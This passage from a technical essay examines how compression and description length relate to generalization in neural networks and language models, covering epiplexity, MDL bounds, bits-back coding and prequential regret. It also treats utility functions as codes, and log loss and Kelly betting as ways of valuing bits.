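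Training also depends on the order of the data, whereas swapping X and Y changes K(X, Y) by a few bits at most. In the discussion after his talk, Sutskever described gradient descent as a weak search in which features that a network learns early tend to persist, so the order of the training examples affects the result. The ideal compressor searches over all programs, so its result doesn't depend on what was learned earlier.

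### Information for a learner with limited computing power

A proposal from January 2026 puts the computing limit into the definition of information. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, start from the two-part code of MDL but allow only programs that run within a time limit T. Let P* be the program that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length and the second term is the average code length of the data under its probabilities. They call the length of P* the *epiplexity* of the data and the second term, for P*, the *time-bounded entropy*. Epiplexity measures the structure that a learner with this time limit can extract, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to it. For supervised learning they replace P(X) with P(Y | X), so that the program pays only for predicting the labels.

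Under this definition, the output of a good pseudorandom generator has almost maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity. The identity that Sutskever needed no longer holds in general. If one-way functions of the kind described above exist, the total entropy depends on which part of the data the learner predicts first, and the difference between the two orders can grow faster than the logarithm of the data's length.

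One of their experiments uses rows of 64 cells, each 0 or 1. A fixed rule gives each cell a new value based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules. The researchers applied a rule 48 times and trained language models to predict the final row from the starting row. Given the starting rows, the ideal description of the final rows is equally short for every rule, consisting of eight bits for the rule's number and a short program to apply it, but the models' results differed greatly between rules.

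| Rule | What happened in training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Loss fell quickly and then stayed level | low | low |
| 30 | Loss did not fall | high | low |
| 54 | Loss kept falling slowly | medium | high |

Rule 54 produces moving patterns that collide in regular ways, and a model that lacks the computing power to simulate all 48 steps can learn those patterns instead. When the researchers let a model with enough computing power work through the intermediate rows, it abruptly switched to what was probably the short simulation, and the measured epiplexity dropped. More computing power usually reveals more structure in natural data, but here it revealed a much simpler description. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives a similar example from finance, in which a risk model can learn about market crises from a deterministic simulator because it receives only the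 simulated prices. If the model also received the simulator's code, the epiplexity of those prices could collapse.

Nobody can search all the fast programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from training runs. The simpler method subtracts the training data's code length under the finished model from its prequential code length. The result is the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the loss falls in a straight line from 8 bits per token to 3 over the first million tokens and then stays there, the estimate is 2.5 million bits. This method relies on an identity that can fail under time limits. A stricter method takes two to ten times as long and typically gives estimates several times smaller, but the two methods mostly rank data sets in the same order.

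Epiplexity gives a plausible account of why training on text transfers to more tasks than training on images. Text had the highest epiplexity of the data compared, while over 99% of the information in a collection of small images was random detail. In another experiment, models were trained on chess games in one of two formats, with either the moves before the final position or the position before the moves. Working out the moves from the position is harder, and that format led to higher loss and higher epiplexity. After further training, the models that had learned the harder format were as good as the others at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead, so choosing a format by loss alone would have meant choosing the worse one.

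A later test found a smaller practical benefit. Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, trained five small language models, each on a different kind of text. The epiplexity of the text had a correlation of 0.88 with average accuracy on seven other tasks, though with five data points this is only borderline evidence (p = 0.05). They then used predicted gains in epiplexity to choose which texts a model would train on next. Compared with ordinary sampling, this raised average accuracy from 38.7% to 39.5% for a model with 124 million parameters and from 42.2% to 43.3% for one with 1.3 billion. An existing selection method reached 39.4% and 42.8%.

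### What a utility adds

Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner extracts, but not whether that structure is useful. Finzi and colleagues say that it can't guarantee success on any particular task. The utility view does distinguish useful structure from useless structure. A shop that only wants to know whether its customers are pleased cares about one bit of each 520-bit review. If a correct answer is worth one point, the sentiment unit raises the shop's expected score from 0.5, for guessing, to 0.923. Someone who wanted to know what the product was would value other bits of the same review, but code length counts all the bits equally.

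In terms of utility, Sutskever's starting puzzle is that training raises one score while people care about another. The definition of a utility doesn't explain why the two should rise together. The compression view offers shared structure as an explanation, but success still has to be measured with a score from outside that view. Su and colleagues judged their method by accuracy on chosen tasks, as Radford and colleagues did in 2017.

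Under the utility view, a developer can also choose training data by trying several mixtures and keeping the one that scores best on the tasks of interest. This works if the developer knows the tasks. Finzi and colleagues object that no list of tests covers everything people will ask of a general-purpose model, and that developers who select data by test scores end up fitting the tests. Their alternative avoids that problem, but so far it has improved accuracy by only about one percentage point.

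## Whether compression explains why neural networks generalize

The guarantee that Sutskever took from supervised learning holds only if the learner chooses from a small enough set of functions, a condition large neural networks don't meet. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) demonstrated this with CIFAR-10, whose training set contains 50,000 photographs in ten classes. The researchers replaced every label with a random one and trained standard image classifiers with their usual settings. The networks learned all 50,000 random labels but misclassified 90% of new photographs, no better than guessing. When such networks train on the true labels, they also fit the training set closely, but they classify new photographs well.

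A set of functions that can match every labeling of 50,000 pictures has at least 10^50,000 members. For a set that large, the guarantee allows the test error to exceed the training error by more than 100 percentage points, so it rules out nothing. The usual precautions against overfitting don't explain why networks generalize either. Engineers often add *regularizers*, such as a penalty on large weights (the parameters that set the strength of a network's connections). But Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, report that networks trained on the true labels did only slightly worse without any regularizers.

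On the compression view, we should count the bits needed to describe the function a network has learned, regardless of how many parameters it has. Two networks of the same size could then differ greatly in description length if one has memorized random labels and the other has learned to recognize cats.

### Charging for the network in bits

A refinement of the guarantee makes this idea precise. Before seeing the data, we fix a prefix code that gives every possible network h a code length L(h). Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over n random training examples, every network satisfies

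test error ≤ training error + √((L(h)·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

The proof divides the permitted chance of failure, δ, among the networks, giving each network h a share of δ·2^(−L(h)), where L(h) is the length of its description in bits. By the Kraft inequality, the shares add up to at most δ. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, a network with a 4,000-bit description has a test error at most 17 percentage points above its training error. At about 144,000 bits, the permitted gap reaches 100 percentage points and the bound no longer rules anything out. A million parameters stored at 32 bits each take 32 million bits, which is far over that limit.

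The same argument works for any score with a fixed range, so the utility view can use it too. The utility view needs this argument or a similar one, because a high average score on old examples doesn't by itself guarantee a high score on new ones.

Results on random labels are consistent with the compression view. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, prove by counting programs that almost no set of random labels has a description noticeably shorter than a plain list of the labels. For the CIFAR-10 training set, that list takes 50,000 × log₂ 10 ≈ 166,000 bits. A network that reproduces the random labels from the pictures must therefore contain about that much information, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee that the network will generalize. The remaining question is whether networks trained on true labels have much shorter descriptions.

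### Noisy weights and bits-back coding

Most digits of a stored weight make no difference to a network's answers. Hinton and van Camp used this fact in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993). They trained a bell curve of values for each weight instead of a single value. A wider curve takes fewer bits to describe, but it makes the network's outputs less accurate. Their method minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe the weights and the network's errors.

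*Bits-back coding* gives the exact number of bits needed to describe an imprecise weight. Suppose the agreed code allows 1,024 equally likely values for a weight, and training shows that any of 64 neighboring values would work. The sender takes six random bits, uses them to pick one of the 64 values, and sends that value in ten bits. The sender then uses the resulting network to encode the labels. Once the receiver has decoded the labels, it can run the same training procedure and find the same 64 values. It can then work out the six random bits from the value the sender picked. Those six bits could have carried part of another message, so describing the weight took only four bits.

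A finer grid doesn't change the result. If the grid has 2,048 values and any of 128 would work, the sender uses eleven bits and the receiver recovers seven, for a net of four. In general, the net number of bits is the KL divergence between the trained range and the agreed distribution. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace the technique to a 1990 paper by Wallace, who also developed minimum message length.

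Hinton and van Camp tested the method on 105 peptide molecules, with 128 measurements of each. A network with 521 weights learned to predict how effective each molecule was. They measured its error on 420 other molecules, on a scale where always guessing the average gives an error of 1. Without a penalty on the weights, the network overfitted and had an error of 0.967. Penalizing the number of bits needed to describe the weights reduced the error to 0.286, slightly better than the 0.317 from an ordinary penalty on squared weights.

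However, the shortest total description they found belonged to a network that ignored the measurements and always guessed the average. They called this result "a serious embarrassment" for MDL or for their way of describing weights. To avoid it, they counted only 5% of the weights' description length at first and gradually raised that percentage. With only 105 examples, a useful network may not have saved enough bits to offset those their code needed to describe its weights.

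### Code lengths of image classifiers

Blier and Ollivier compared several codes on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits. The receiver has the pictures and needs the labels. Code lengths are in thousands of bits and include the bits needed for the network.

| Code | MNIST length | MNIST test accuracy | CIFAR-10 length | CIFAR-10 test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list of labels | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
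| Weights at 32 bits each | over 8,600 | 98.4% | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Compressed weights | over 400 | 98.4% | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Noisy weights with bits-back | 22.2 | 98.2% | 89.0 | 66.5% |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

(The paper's text gives different figures for noisy weights: 24,100 bits and 95.5% on MNIST, and 61.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10.)

Sending the network's weights directly takes far more bits than listing the labels. The prequential code, in which sender and receiver retrain the network as the labels arrive, needs only 0.9 bits per CIFAR-10 label, compared with 3.3 for a plain list. The code is inefficient at first because a large network trained on few pictures predicts badly. On CIFAR-10, the best network needed 5,000 labels before its running total of bits fell below that of the plain list.

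These results show that networks with many parameters can still compress data. They don't explain generalization, because the length of a prequential code is the sum of the network's losses on new examples throughout training. A network that generalizes well from both small and large training sets must therefore have a short prequential code.

The noisy-weights result also fits poorly with the compression view. Blier and Ollivier trained those networks to minimize their description length and chose the ones with the shortest descriptions, but the chosen networks predicted much worse than ordinary ones. The prequential code gave a shorter description for a better network, so the problem may be the noisy-weights code. Still, reducing a measured description length doesn't reliably improve predictions.

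### Prequential regret

The prequential code length covers both the labels and whatever the network learned from them. To isolate the second part, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, use the *prequential regret*,

R = L_preq − L̂,

where L_preq is the prequential code length of the training labels and L̂ is the finished network's total log loss on the same labels. Finzi and colleagues used the same subtraction to estimate epiplexity.

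Every bit of the prequential code encodes a label, so it isn't obvious that any of them describe the network. Yang and colleagues prove that, on average, enough of them do. If X stands for the inputs, Y for the labels and θ for the trained weights, then

E[R] ≥ H(θ | X) − H(θ | X, Y) + E[KL(P ‖ Q)].

H(θ | X) is the average number of bits needed to specify the weights to someone who knows the inputs and the training procedure but not the labels. H(θ | X, Y) is the part of that average that comes from random choices in training, such as the order of the examples, and bits-back coding recovers those bits. The last term, which compares the true label probabilities P with the prequential predictions Q, is never negative, so the average regret is at least the description length of the weights.

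The theorem applies only if the finished network gives its training labels at least as high a probability as would an ideal observer who knew the inputs, the training procedure and the finished weights. This condition plausibly holds if the network fits the labels almost perfectly and many other labelings could have produced the same weights. It fails if the network fits badly, or if the weights practically reveal the labels. Nobody can check the condition directly for a real network.

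The code behind this description length is also built from the networks that training would produce on labels from the true source, so using it requires knowing how the labels depend on the pictures. If each picture has only one possible label and training involves no random choices, encoding the weights takes zero bits.

Yang and colleagues also derive bounds on the number of errors in a fixed test set, but these are too loose to exclude any number of errors. With m training examples and n test examples, their code must also specify which examples were used for training, and there are C(m + n, m) possibilities. If training involves no random choices, the bound can exclude a number of test errors only if its probability is below δ/2 divided by C(m + n, m). The probability that n randomly placed errors all fall in the test set is 1/C(m + n, m), which is above that threshold. A network with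 no training errors and no regret could therefore get every test label wrong without violating the bound.

The main support for regret is therefore experimental. Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10, each on 15,000 pictures, varying the depth, batch size, weight penalty, random seed and choice of pictures. They encoded the labels in up to 40 blocks of growing size and retrained the network after each block. Among networks with a training accuracy above 85%, regret had a Pearson correlation of 0.921 with the gap between test and training loss, and 0.917 with the gap in classification error. The best rival measure, which estimates the information in both weights and internal representations, had correlations of 0.844 and 0.720. An estimate based on the weights alone had correlations of 0.25 and 0.08.

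On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the correlations across 99 networks were also above 0.9. Three of the networks had negative regret, which can't be a description length. They were small and had such a strong weight penalty that they got fewer than a quarter of their training labels right, so they don't meet the theorem's condition.

Much of this correlation follows from how regret is defined. Regret per label is the average loss on labels the network hasn't yet trained on, minus the finished network's training loss. The generalization gap is the loss on test labels minus the same training loss. The main difference is that regret includes the losses of earlier, less trained versions of the network. The comparison omits a simpler measure, the loss on one held-out part of the training set. The experiments also cover only image classifiers, so they don't show whether the correlation holds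 for language models.

### Excess description length

Regret counts memorized labels as part of what a network has learned. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) studies whether further training teaches a language model something new or draws out what it has already learned, and it defines a measure meant to count only what carries over to new examples. Like regret, this *excess description length* (EDL) starts from the prequential code length, but it subtracts n times the finished model's average loss on test examples.

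The difference is clearest with random labels. Suppose there are 1,000 labels, each equally likely to be yes or no, and each is encoded before the network trains on it. The network can memorize the labels it has seen, but each new one still takes one bit, so the total is about 1,000 bits. If the labels instead follow a rule that the network masters after 50 examples at one bit each, the total is about 50 bits.

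| Labels | Prequential code | Loss on the training labels | Loss on 1,000 new labels | Regret | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, memorized | 1,000 bits | 0 | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits | 0 |
| From a simple rule | 50 bits | 0 | 0 | 50 bits | 50 bits |

A real network that has memorized random labels may also make confident predictions on new examples. It then loses more than one bit on each, and EDL falls below zero. Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL can't be negative on average if no training step is expected to worsen predictions on new data.

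They also explain that a single yes-or-no label can sometimes teach more than one bit. Suppose a learner considers 1,024 rules equally likely, and only one of them gives the answer "yes" for a certain picture. If the label is "yes", it eliminates the other 1,023 rules and removes ten bits of uncertainty. A learner that averages over the rules would have given "yes" a probability of 1/1,024, so the label's code length is also ten bits. But a "yes" is rare here, and averaged over all the rules, the picture's label removes only about 0.01 bits. No yes-or-no label can remove more than one bit on average, and one such example can add at most one bit to EDL on average.

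A few examples can change a model's behavior a lot if the model already has a short list of candidates. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model could reasonably answer "4" or "a simple addition problem", and one example may be enough to show which kind of answer the user wants. Conversely, a rule that saves one bit on 1% of inputs adds only 0.01 bits per example to the expected improvement, however long it took to learn. EDL is useful for measuring what a model has learned, but it can't explain generalization because its definition already includes the test loss.

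### Complexity during grokking

In an effect called *grokking*, a network first memorizes its training data and only much later learns to handle new cases. The usual examples are small networks that learn arithmetic with remainders, such as multiplying two numbers and giving the remainder after division by 97. A table of the answers for all 9,409 pairs takes about 62,000 bits, while a program for the rule fits on one line. If a network replaced the table with the rule, its description should become much shorter.

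DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, measured how small a network's weights could be compressed at different points in training. The compressed size of the raw weights barely changes, because they are mostly noise from the random starting values and the training process. The researchers therefore rounded and simplified the weights as far as they could without changing the training loss by more than a set amount, then compressed the result with an ordinary file compressor. The resulting files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those made by compressing the raw weights.

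In DeMoss and colleagues' example, a small transformer got every training answer right after a few hundred steps but needed about 100,000 to generalize. The network's compressed size rose while it memorized, then fell as it began to answer new problems correctly. Without regularization, the size stayed high and the network never generalized.

This is better evidence for the compression view than a correlation across finished networks, because within a single network the description shrinks as the answers improve. It still doesn't establish the cause. The timing doesn't show which change came first, and the penalty on large weights could produce both. *Deep Neural Networks Training Efficiency* (2026) lists other proposed explanations, including movements of the boundaries between a network's linear regions. The networks and tasks are also tiny, and few practical problems have a one-line solution.

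### Bounds for language models

For language models, researchers have used description lengths to derive bounds that rule out some levels of error on new data. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) explains that early attempts struggled because they treated each document as one example, and modern models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. A meaningful bound required compressing the model more than 100-fold, which ruined its predictions. Newer bounds count individual tokens (words or pieces of words), which are far more numerous than documents.

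The best results so far come from Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*. They point out that regret, which subtracts the final loss from the length of the prequential code, doesn't produce a message that could be used to reconstruct the network. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) estimates description lengths with the same kind of subtraction. The prequential code itself does allow reconstruction, but some of its length goes to encoding the exact wording of the training text, including details from which the model learns nothing.

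Requential coding avoids that overhead by training a model on samples it generates itself. The sender and receiver start with identical copies of this student model and the same random seed, so they can generate the same numbered list of samples from it. The sender also has a teacher model, which trains on real text. At each step the sender picks a sample from the list, using a rule that makes the picks follow the teacher's distribution, and transmits only its number. This takes about KL(teacher ‖ student) bits, which is almost zero when the student's distribution is already close to the teacher's. Both sides then train the student on the chosen sample.

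For models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio, the code takes roughly one bit per parameter. The previous best bounds used weights rounded to four bits. The bound on the gap between training and test loss, in natural-logarithm units per token, is

C·ln V + (Σ + √2)·√C, where C ≈ L·ln 2 / D.

Here L is the model's description length in bits, D the number of training tokens, V the number of different tokens, and Σ a measure of how much the losses vary. With 50,000 different tokens and 20 training tokens per parameter, a code that uses four bits per parameter gives a bound on the gap of at least 2.9 bits per token, even if Σ is zero. At one bit per parameter, the bound is at least 0.9. These bounds are still large, but Qiu and colleagues found that the number of bits per parameter keeps falling as models and their training data grow together, so the bound tightens. At a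 fixed loss, larger models even had shorter total descriptions than smaller ones. When a model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was best after about one pass and then got worse, which is consistent with when memorization was expected to begin.

The bound applies to the student, and the code doesn't describe the teacher. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) similarly objects that bounds in earlier work apply to a compressed model and may not hold for the original. Qiu and colleagues reply that every lossy method of compressing a network has this limitation. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) instead uses a bound with a penalty for choosing a limited pool of concepts, plus terms for the accuracy lost when those concepts replace the full model.

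### From a bound to an explanation

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that such results leave a gap in the explanation. In the classical theory, the guarantee depends on how many functions the learner can choose from, not on how simple each one is. A list of 1,024 complicated rules carries the same guarantee as a list of 1,024 simple ones, because ten bits are enough to name a rule on either list. Having few parameters doesn't guarantee generalization either. The curves sin(αx) have only one parameter, yet there are sets of points of any size that they can split into two groups in every possible way, given the right α for each split.

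Many researchers have recently argued instead that training favors simple functions among those that fit the data, and they present this as Occam's razor. The classical theory connects the simplicity of a set of functions to good predictions, but Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that does the same for an individual function. They think researchers use the word "simplicity" in place of such a theorem, and they also raise the familiar objection that description length depends on the code.

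The bound based on L(h) concerns individual networks, so it looks like a counterexample. They answer that it gives a useful result only if the networks that fit the data have short descriptions in a code chosen beforehand, which depends on the data. This is correct, but compression still partly explains generalization. When a network with a short description in such a code fits a large training set, the fit is very unlikely to be due to luck, whichever code was chosen. The bound can't explain why networks with such short descriptions can fit real data, or why gradient descent finds them.

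Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to fill the gap. They find the assumption that the world is simple too sweeping, and inferring it from the success of machine learning would be circular. People might also collect and sort data in ways that leave simple patterns for a machine to find, which is more plausible for curated photographs than for text gathered from the internet. Or the assumption might hold only in some fields, in which case each field needs its own explanation.

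Wrong labels are a harder problem. Suppose a random 10% of CIFAR-10's labels are wrong in both the training and test sets. The description of a network that fits all 50,000 training labels has to encode the errors, which takes at least 39,000 bits. The bound then allows a test error of 52%, despite zero training error. A network with a 4,000-bit description that ignored the wrong labels would have a training error of 10% and a bound of 27%. By this measure, the network that memorizes the errors should do much worse, but Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that modern networks can fit noisy data perfectly and still predict well. Description length doesn't explain why memorizing the errors does so little harm.

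## Turning a utility function into a code and a code into a utility function

We can measure preferences in bits, as we did with labels, text and a network's weights. Given a utility for each outcome on a finite list, we can build a code in which better outcomes have shorter codewords. An agent that maximizes expected utility then also minimizes the expected length of the outcome's codeword. Wentworth (2021) derived this equivalence in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, written for readers interested in AI alignment.

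### From utilities to code lengths

Let u(x) be the utility of outcome x. Wentworth defines a probability distribution

P(x) = exp(a·u(x)) / Z,

where a is any positive number and Z is the sum of exp(a·u(x)) over all outcomes, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The matching code lengths are

−log₂ P(x) = log₂ Z − (a / ln 2)·u(x).

Since log₂ Z is the same for every outcome, the expected code length is a constant minus a positive multiple of the expected utility, so raising the expected utility lowers the expected code length.

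Suppose three outcomes have utilities 0, 1 and 2, and let a = ln 2, which makes one unit of utility equal to one bit. The exponentials are 1, 2 and 4, so the probabilities are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and the code lengths are 2.81, 1.81 and 0.81 bits. An agent can have the middle outcome for certain, or take a gamble with a 40% chance of the worst outcome and a 60% chance of the best. The certain outcome takes 1.81 bits and the gamble takes 0.4 × 2.81 + 0.6 × 0.81 = 1.61 bits on average, so the gamble is better by 0.2 bits. It is also better by 0.2 units of utility, since its expected utility is 1.2 and the certain outcome's is 1.

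Wentworth explains in the comments that the distribution P represents what the world is being steered toward. P isn't a belief, so the agent doesn't think that the best outcome has a probability of 4/7. Its actual beliefs are the 40% and 60% in the gamble. *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* gives the example of a builder whose code has short codewords for states of the world that contain a house and long ones for states that contain piles of lumber. Building the house shortens the description of the world in that code.

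### Making the world look like a model

An expected code length is a cross-entropy, so it is the entropy of the outcome distribution plus that distribution's KL divergence from P. The table shows this split for the two options above and two others.

| Option | Expected utility | Expected code length | Entropy | KL divergence from P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of 1 for certain | 1 | 1.81 | 0 | 1.81 |
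| Gamble, 40% on 0 and 60% on 2 | 1.2 | 1.61 | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| Lottery with the probabilities in P | 1.43 | 1.38 | 1.38 | 0 |
| Utility of 2 for certain | 2 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |

Wentworth interprets the KL term as the goal of making the world look like the model P. That goal alone would favor the lottery, which matches P perfectly, but the agent prefers getting the best outcome for certain because that has no entropy. As one commenter noted, an agent with complete control would put all the probability on the best outcome.

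The interpretation works if the agent can't change the entropy, and Wentworth shows how to rewrite a problem so that this holds. Suppose the random draw for the 40/60 gamble happens whether or not the agent accepts the gamble, and we count its result as part of the outcome. Both options then have an entropy of 0.97 bits. The new code gives the two results of the draw equal probability, which adds one bit to every codeword. The KL divergence is now 1.84 bits for the certain outcome and 1.64 for the gamble, so the divergence alone ranks them correctly. But even the best outcome for certain is 0.84 bits away from the new target, so "as close as possible to P" can still be not very close.

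### Utilities without an upper limit

No codeword can be shorter than zero bits, so every code sets an upper limit on how good an outcome can be. Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out in the comments that many utility functions have no such limit. For example, someone who wants as many paperclips as possible would always prefer one more. Rohin Shah replied that a world with room for more paperclips also has more possible states, so an unoptimized state of that world takes more bits to describe, which leaves more bits to save.

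Wentworth's own answer is to cap the number of paperclips and then raise the cap. Suppose each paperclip has a utility of 1 and a = ln 2. With a cap of 10, a world with nine paperclips takes about 2 bits and a world with ten takes about 1. With a cap of 100, the same two worlds take 92 and 91 bits. Both lengths grow without limit as the cap rises, but the tenth paperclip always saves one bit. Wentworth therefore drops the part that becomes infinite and keeps the differences in length.

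This preserves the ranking of outcomes, but the result is no longer a code, because without a cap Z is infinite and no prefix code has the required lengths. The result is just the original utility function in different units. Z can be infinite even with an upper limit on utility, as it would be if every possible number of paperclips had a utility of 1.

### How much a saved bit means

A commenter called localdeity doubted that the equivalence should be called compression. Suppose the world has 2^100 possible states, so that specifying one takes 100 bits, and someone likes a random three quarters of them. A code that covers only the liked states still needs 99.58 bits per state. Satisfying this person completely therefore saves only 0.42 bits, whether the other states are slightly annoying or catastrophic.

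Wentworth called this "a feature, not a bug", because such a person's wishes are easy to satisfy, and satisfying them leaves other agents almost all of their options. He added that utility has no natural unit, whereas with bits we can tell whether a change is large or small.

That is true if we count states, but not if we build the code from the utility function, because we can choose a freely. The figure of 0.42 bits comes from a code that leaves out the disliked states, which is the limit as a grows. With utilities of 0 and 1 and a = ln 2, a liked state takes 99.81 bits and a disliked one 100.81, so replacing a disliked state with a liked one saves one bit. Doubling a makes the saving two bits without changing any of the person's choices, so the number of bits is as arbitrary as the unit of utility.

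Counting states doesn't measure effort either. In another of localdeity's examples, a wall has ten rows of ten cubbyholes. One person wants ten heavy rocks in the bottom row, another wants them in the left column, and a third wants them in the top row. Each wants one arrangement out of about 17 trillion, a reduction of 44 bits, but filling the top row takes the most work. Wentworth replied that work matters because the energy could have saved bits elsewhere, so the count should include the rest of the world. This is reasonable, but it means that we can't work out how much effort a goal takes from its code alone.

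Code length in this construction measures how undesirable an outcome is. It measures simplicity only if the agent happens to like simple things, although the word "compression" can also suggest that agents prefer simple worlds. A commenter called Sonata Green asked about someone who wants a wall with as many holes as possible, even though each hole makes the wall more complicated. Wentworth answered that smooth walls should get even longer codewords. For instance, if there are a million ways to arrange the holes, each pitted wall might take 20 bits and the one smooth wall 30. A short program can describe the smooth wall, so its Kolmogorov complexity is low, but its codeword is long because this person dislikes it.

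### Log loss as one utility among many

Turning a code into a utility function is easier, because minus the code length of an outcome can serve as its utility. For a predictor, this utility is minus the log loss, so the compression view corresponds to one particular choice of utility.

*A conversion between utility and information* (Ortega and Braun, 2009) argues that the logarithm follows from two requirements on rewards. More probable events must have higher rewards, and rewards must add up, so that the reward for having coffee and a croissant equals the reward for the coffee plus the reward for the croissant given the coffee. The only rewards that satisfy both requirements have the form k·log P, where k is a positive constant and P is the event's probability. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) describes a similar constant as a conversion factor between utility and information.

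The condition that probable events are desirable makes sense if the probabilities describe what a system tends to bring about. It doesn't hold for ordinary beliefs. In the umbrella example, rain had a probability of 0.6, but the walker didn't want to get wet. In *An Information Theory For Preferences*, Abbas translates utility into probability differently, by rescaling utility to run from 0 to 1 and using its slope as a probability density. If the utility of money rises steeply at first and then levels off, the density is highest for small sums, where an extra dollar matters most. Wentworth's construction, by contrast, gives the highest probability to the largest sum.

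Even for scoring predictions, there are alternatives to log loss. The *Brier loss* of a forecast is the square of the difference between 1 and the probability it gave to what happened. Suppose 100 events all occur. One forecaster gave each event a probability of 0.8, while another gave 97 of them a probability of 0.99 and the other three 0.0001.

| Forecaster | Total log loss | Total Brier loss |
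|---|---|---|
| Always 0.8 | 32.2 bits | 4.0 |
| Usually 0.99, three times 0.0001 | 41.3 bits | 3.0 |

The cautious forecaster gives the shorter code, but the confident one has the better Brier loss, because the Brier loss for a single event can't exceed 1, while log loss has no maximum. The cautious forecaster is therefore better if we judge by compression, but if we judge by utility, the better forecaster depends on what the forecasts are for.

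Log loss has a special status in theory. *The fundamental nature of the log loss function* (2015) proves that a method optimal for a sequence under log loss is also optimal under a broad class of other losses, while a method can be optimal under Brier loss but not under log loss. This result concerns an ideal kind of optimality from the theory of random sequences, so it doesn't help us choose between two imperfect forecasters. Grünwald and Dawid's *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory* shows that a link between maximizing entropy and minimizing worst-case expected loss, already known for log loss, extends to arbitrary losses, so part of the theory no longer depends on measuring loss in bits.

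### Bits as doublings of wealth

Bits are worth a definite amount of money to one kind of gambler. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined someone who receives baseball results over a private wire while bookmakers are still taking bets at even odds. If the wire is always right, the gambler can bet everything each time. Each result carries one bit of information and lets the gambler double their capital.

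Now suppose the wire is right only 75% of the time. A gambler who stakes everything multiplies the expected capital by 1.5 with each bet. After ten bets the expected capital is 58 times the original, but the chance of not being bankrupt is under 6%. Kelly's gambler stakes half the capital each time, which multiplies it by 1.5 after a win and 0.5 after a loss. The average number of doublings per bet is

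0.75 × log₂ 1.5 + 0.25 × log₂ 0.5 = 0.19.

An ideal code saved 188.7 bits on the string of 750 As and 250 Bs, or about 0.189 bits per symbol. A gambler who wins 750 bets and loses 250 ends with 188.7 doublings of their money, or about 0.189 doublings per bet.

Grünwald (1998) gives the general rule in his doctoral thesis. If there are k possible outcomes, a winning ticket pays k times its price, and the gambler divides all the capital among the tickets in proportion to P, then n bets multiply the capital by kⁿ·P(x), where x is the sequence of results. The number of doublings is n·log₂ k, the length of a plain code, minus the code length of x under P, so each bit saved adds one doubling. With a wrong model, the gambler loses growth equal to the KL divergence. Someone who thinks the wire is right 90% of the time stakes 80% of the capital and gets only 0.06 doublings per bet instead of 0.19.

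We can describe Kelly's gambler as maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth. With a different utility, bits and value no longer match. Kelly gives the example of a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should put the whole dollar on the outcome with the highest expected return. He makes the same bet whether he believes the wire is right 75% of the time or 51%, so he earns no more with the better model, although it saves 0.17 bits per game.

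A gambler who can reinvest and whose utility is the square root of wealth also stakes 80% of the capital when they know the wire is right 75% of the time. An observer who saw only the bets couldn't tell this person from a Kelly gambler who mistakenly believes the wire is right 90% of the time. The same behavior can come from an accurate model with one utility or an inaccurate model with another.

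Kelly said that the logarithm had nothing to do with how the gambler valued money. It appears because the logarithms of repeated gains add up, so they average out in the long run. He also rejected assigning a general cost to every transmission error, because this could be used to "analyze nearly any branch of human endeavor" and was too general to explain anything about communication. People now make much the same complaint about the utility view of machine learning.

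### Turning any loss into a code length

Statisticians who use MDL face a related problem. To encode data with the help of a hypothesis they need probabilities, but a polynomial or a yes-or-no classifier provides only answers. Grünwald's thesis solves this with the same exponential that Wentworth later used, and a conference paper, *Viewing All Models as "Probabilistic"* (Grünwald, 1999), followed a year later. For a hypothesis H, an input x and a possible answer y, he defines

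P(y | x, H) = exp(−β·loss) / Z,

where the loss measures how badly H's answer fits y, β is a positive number, and Z is the sum of the exponentials over all possible answers. Each bit of code length then reflects a fixed amount of loss, apart from a constant.

Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no labels right. If β = ln 2, each correct answer takes 0.58 bits and each mistake takes one bit more, for a total of 68.5 bits. If β is instead chosen to fit the data, it equals ln 9, and correct answers take 0.15 bits each while mistakes take 3.32. The total falls to 46.9 bits, plus a few bits to tell the receiver β. The fitted code is the ordinary code for a classifier with a 10% error rate. Squared error turns into a bell curve around the prediction in the same way, with β setting its width.

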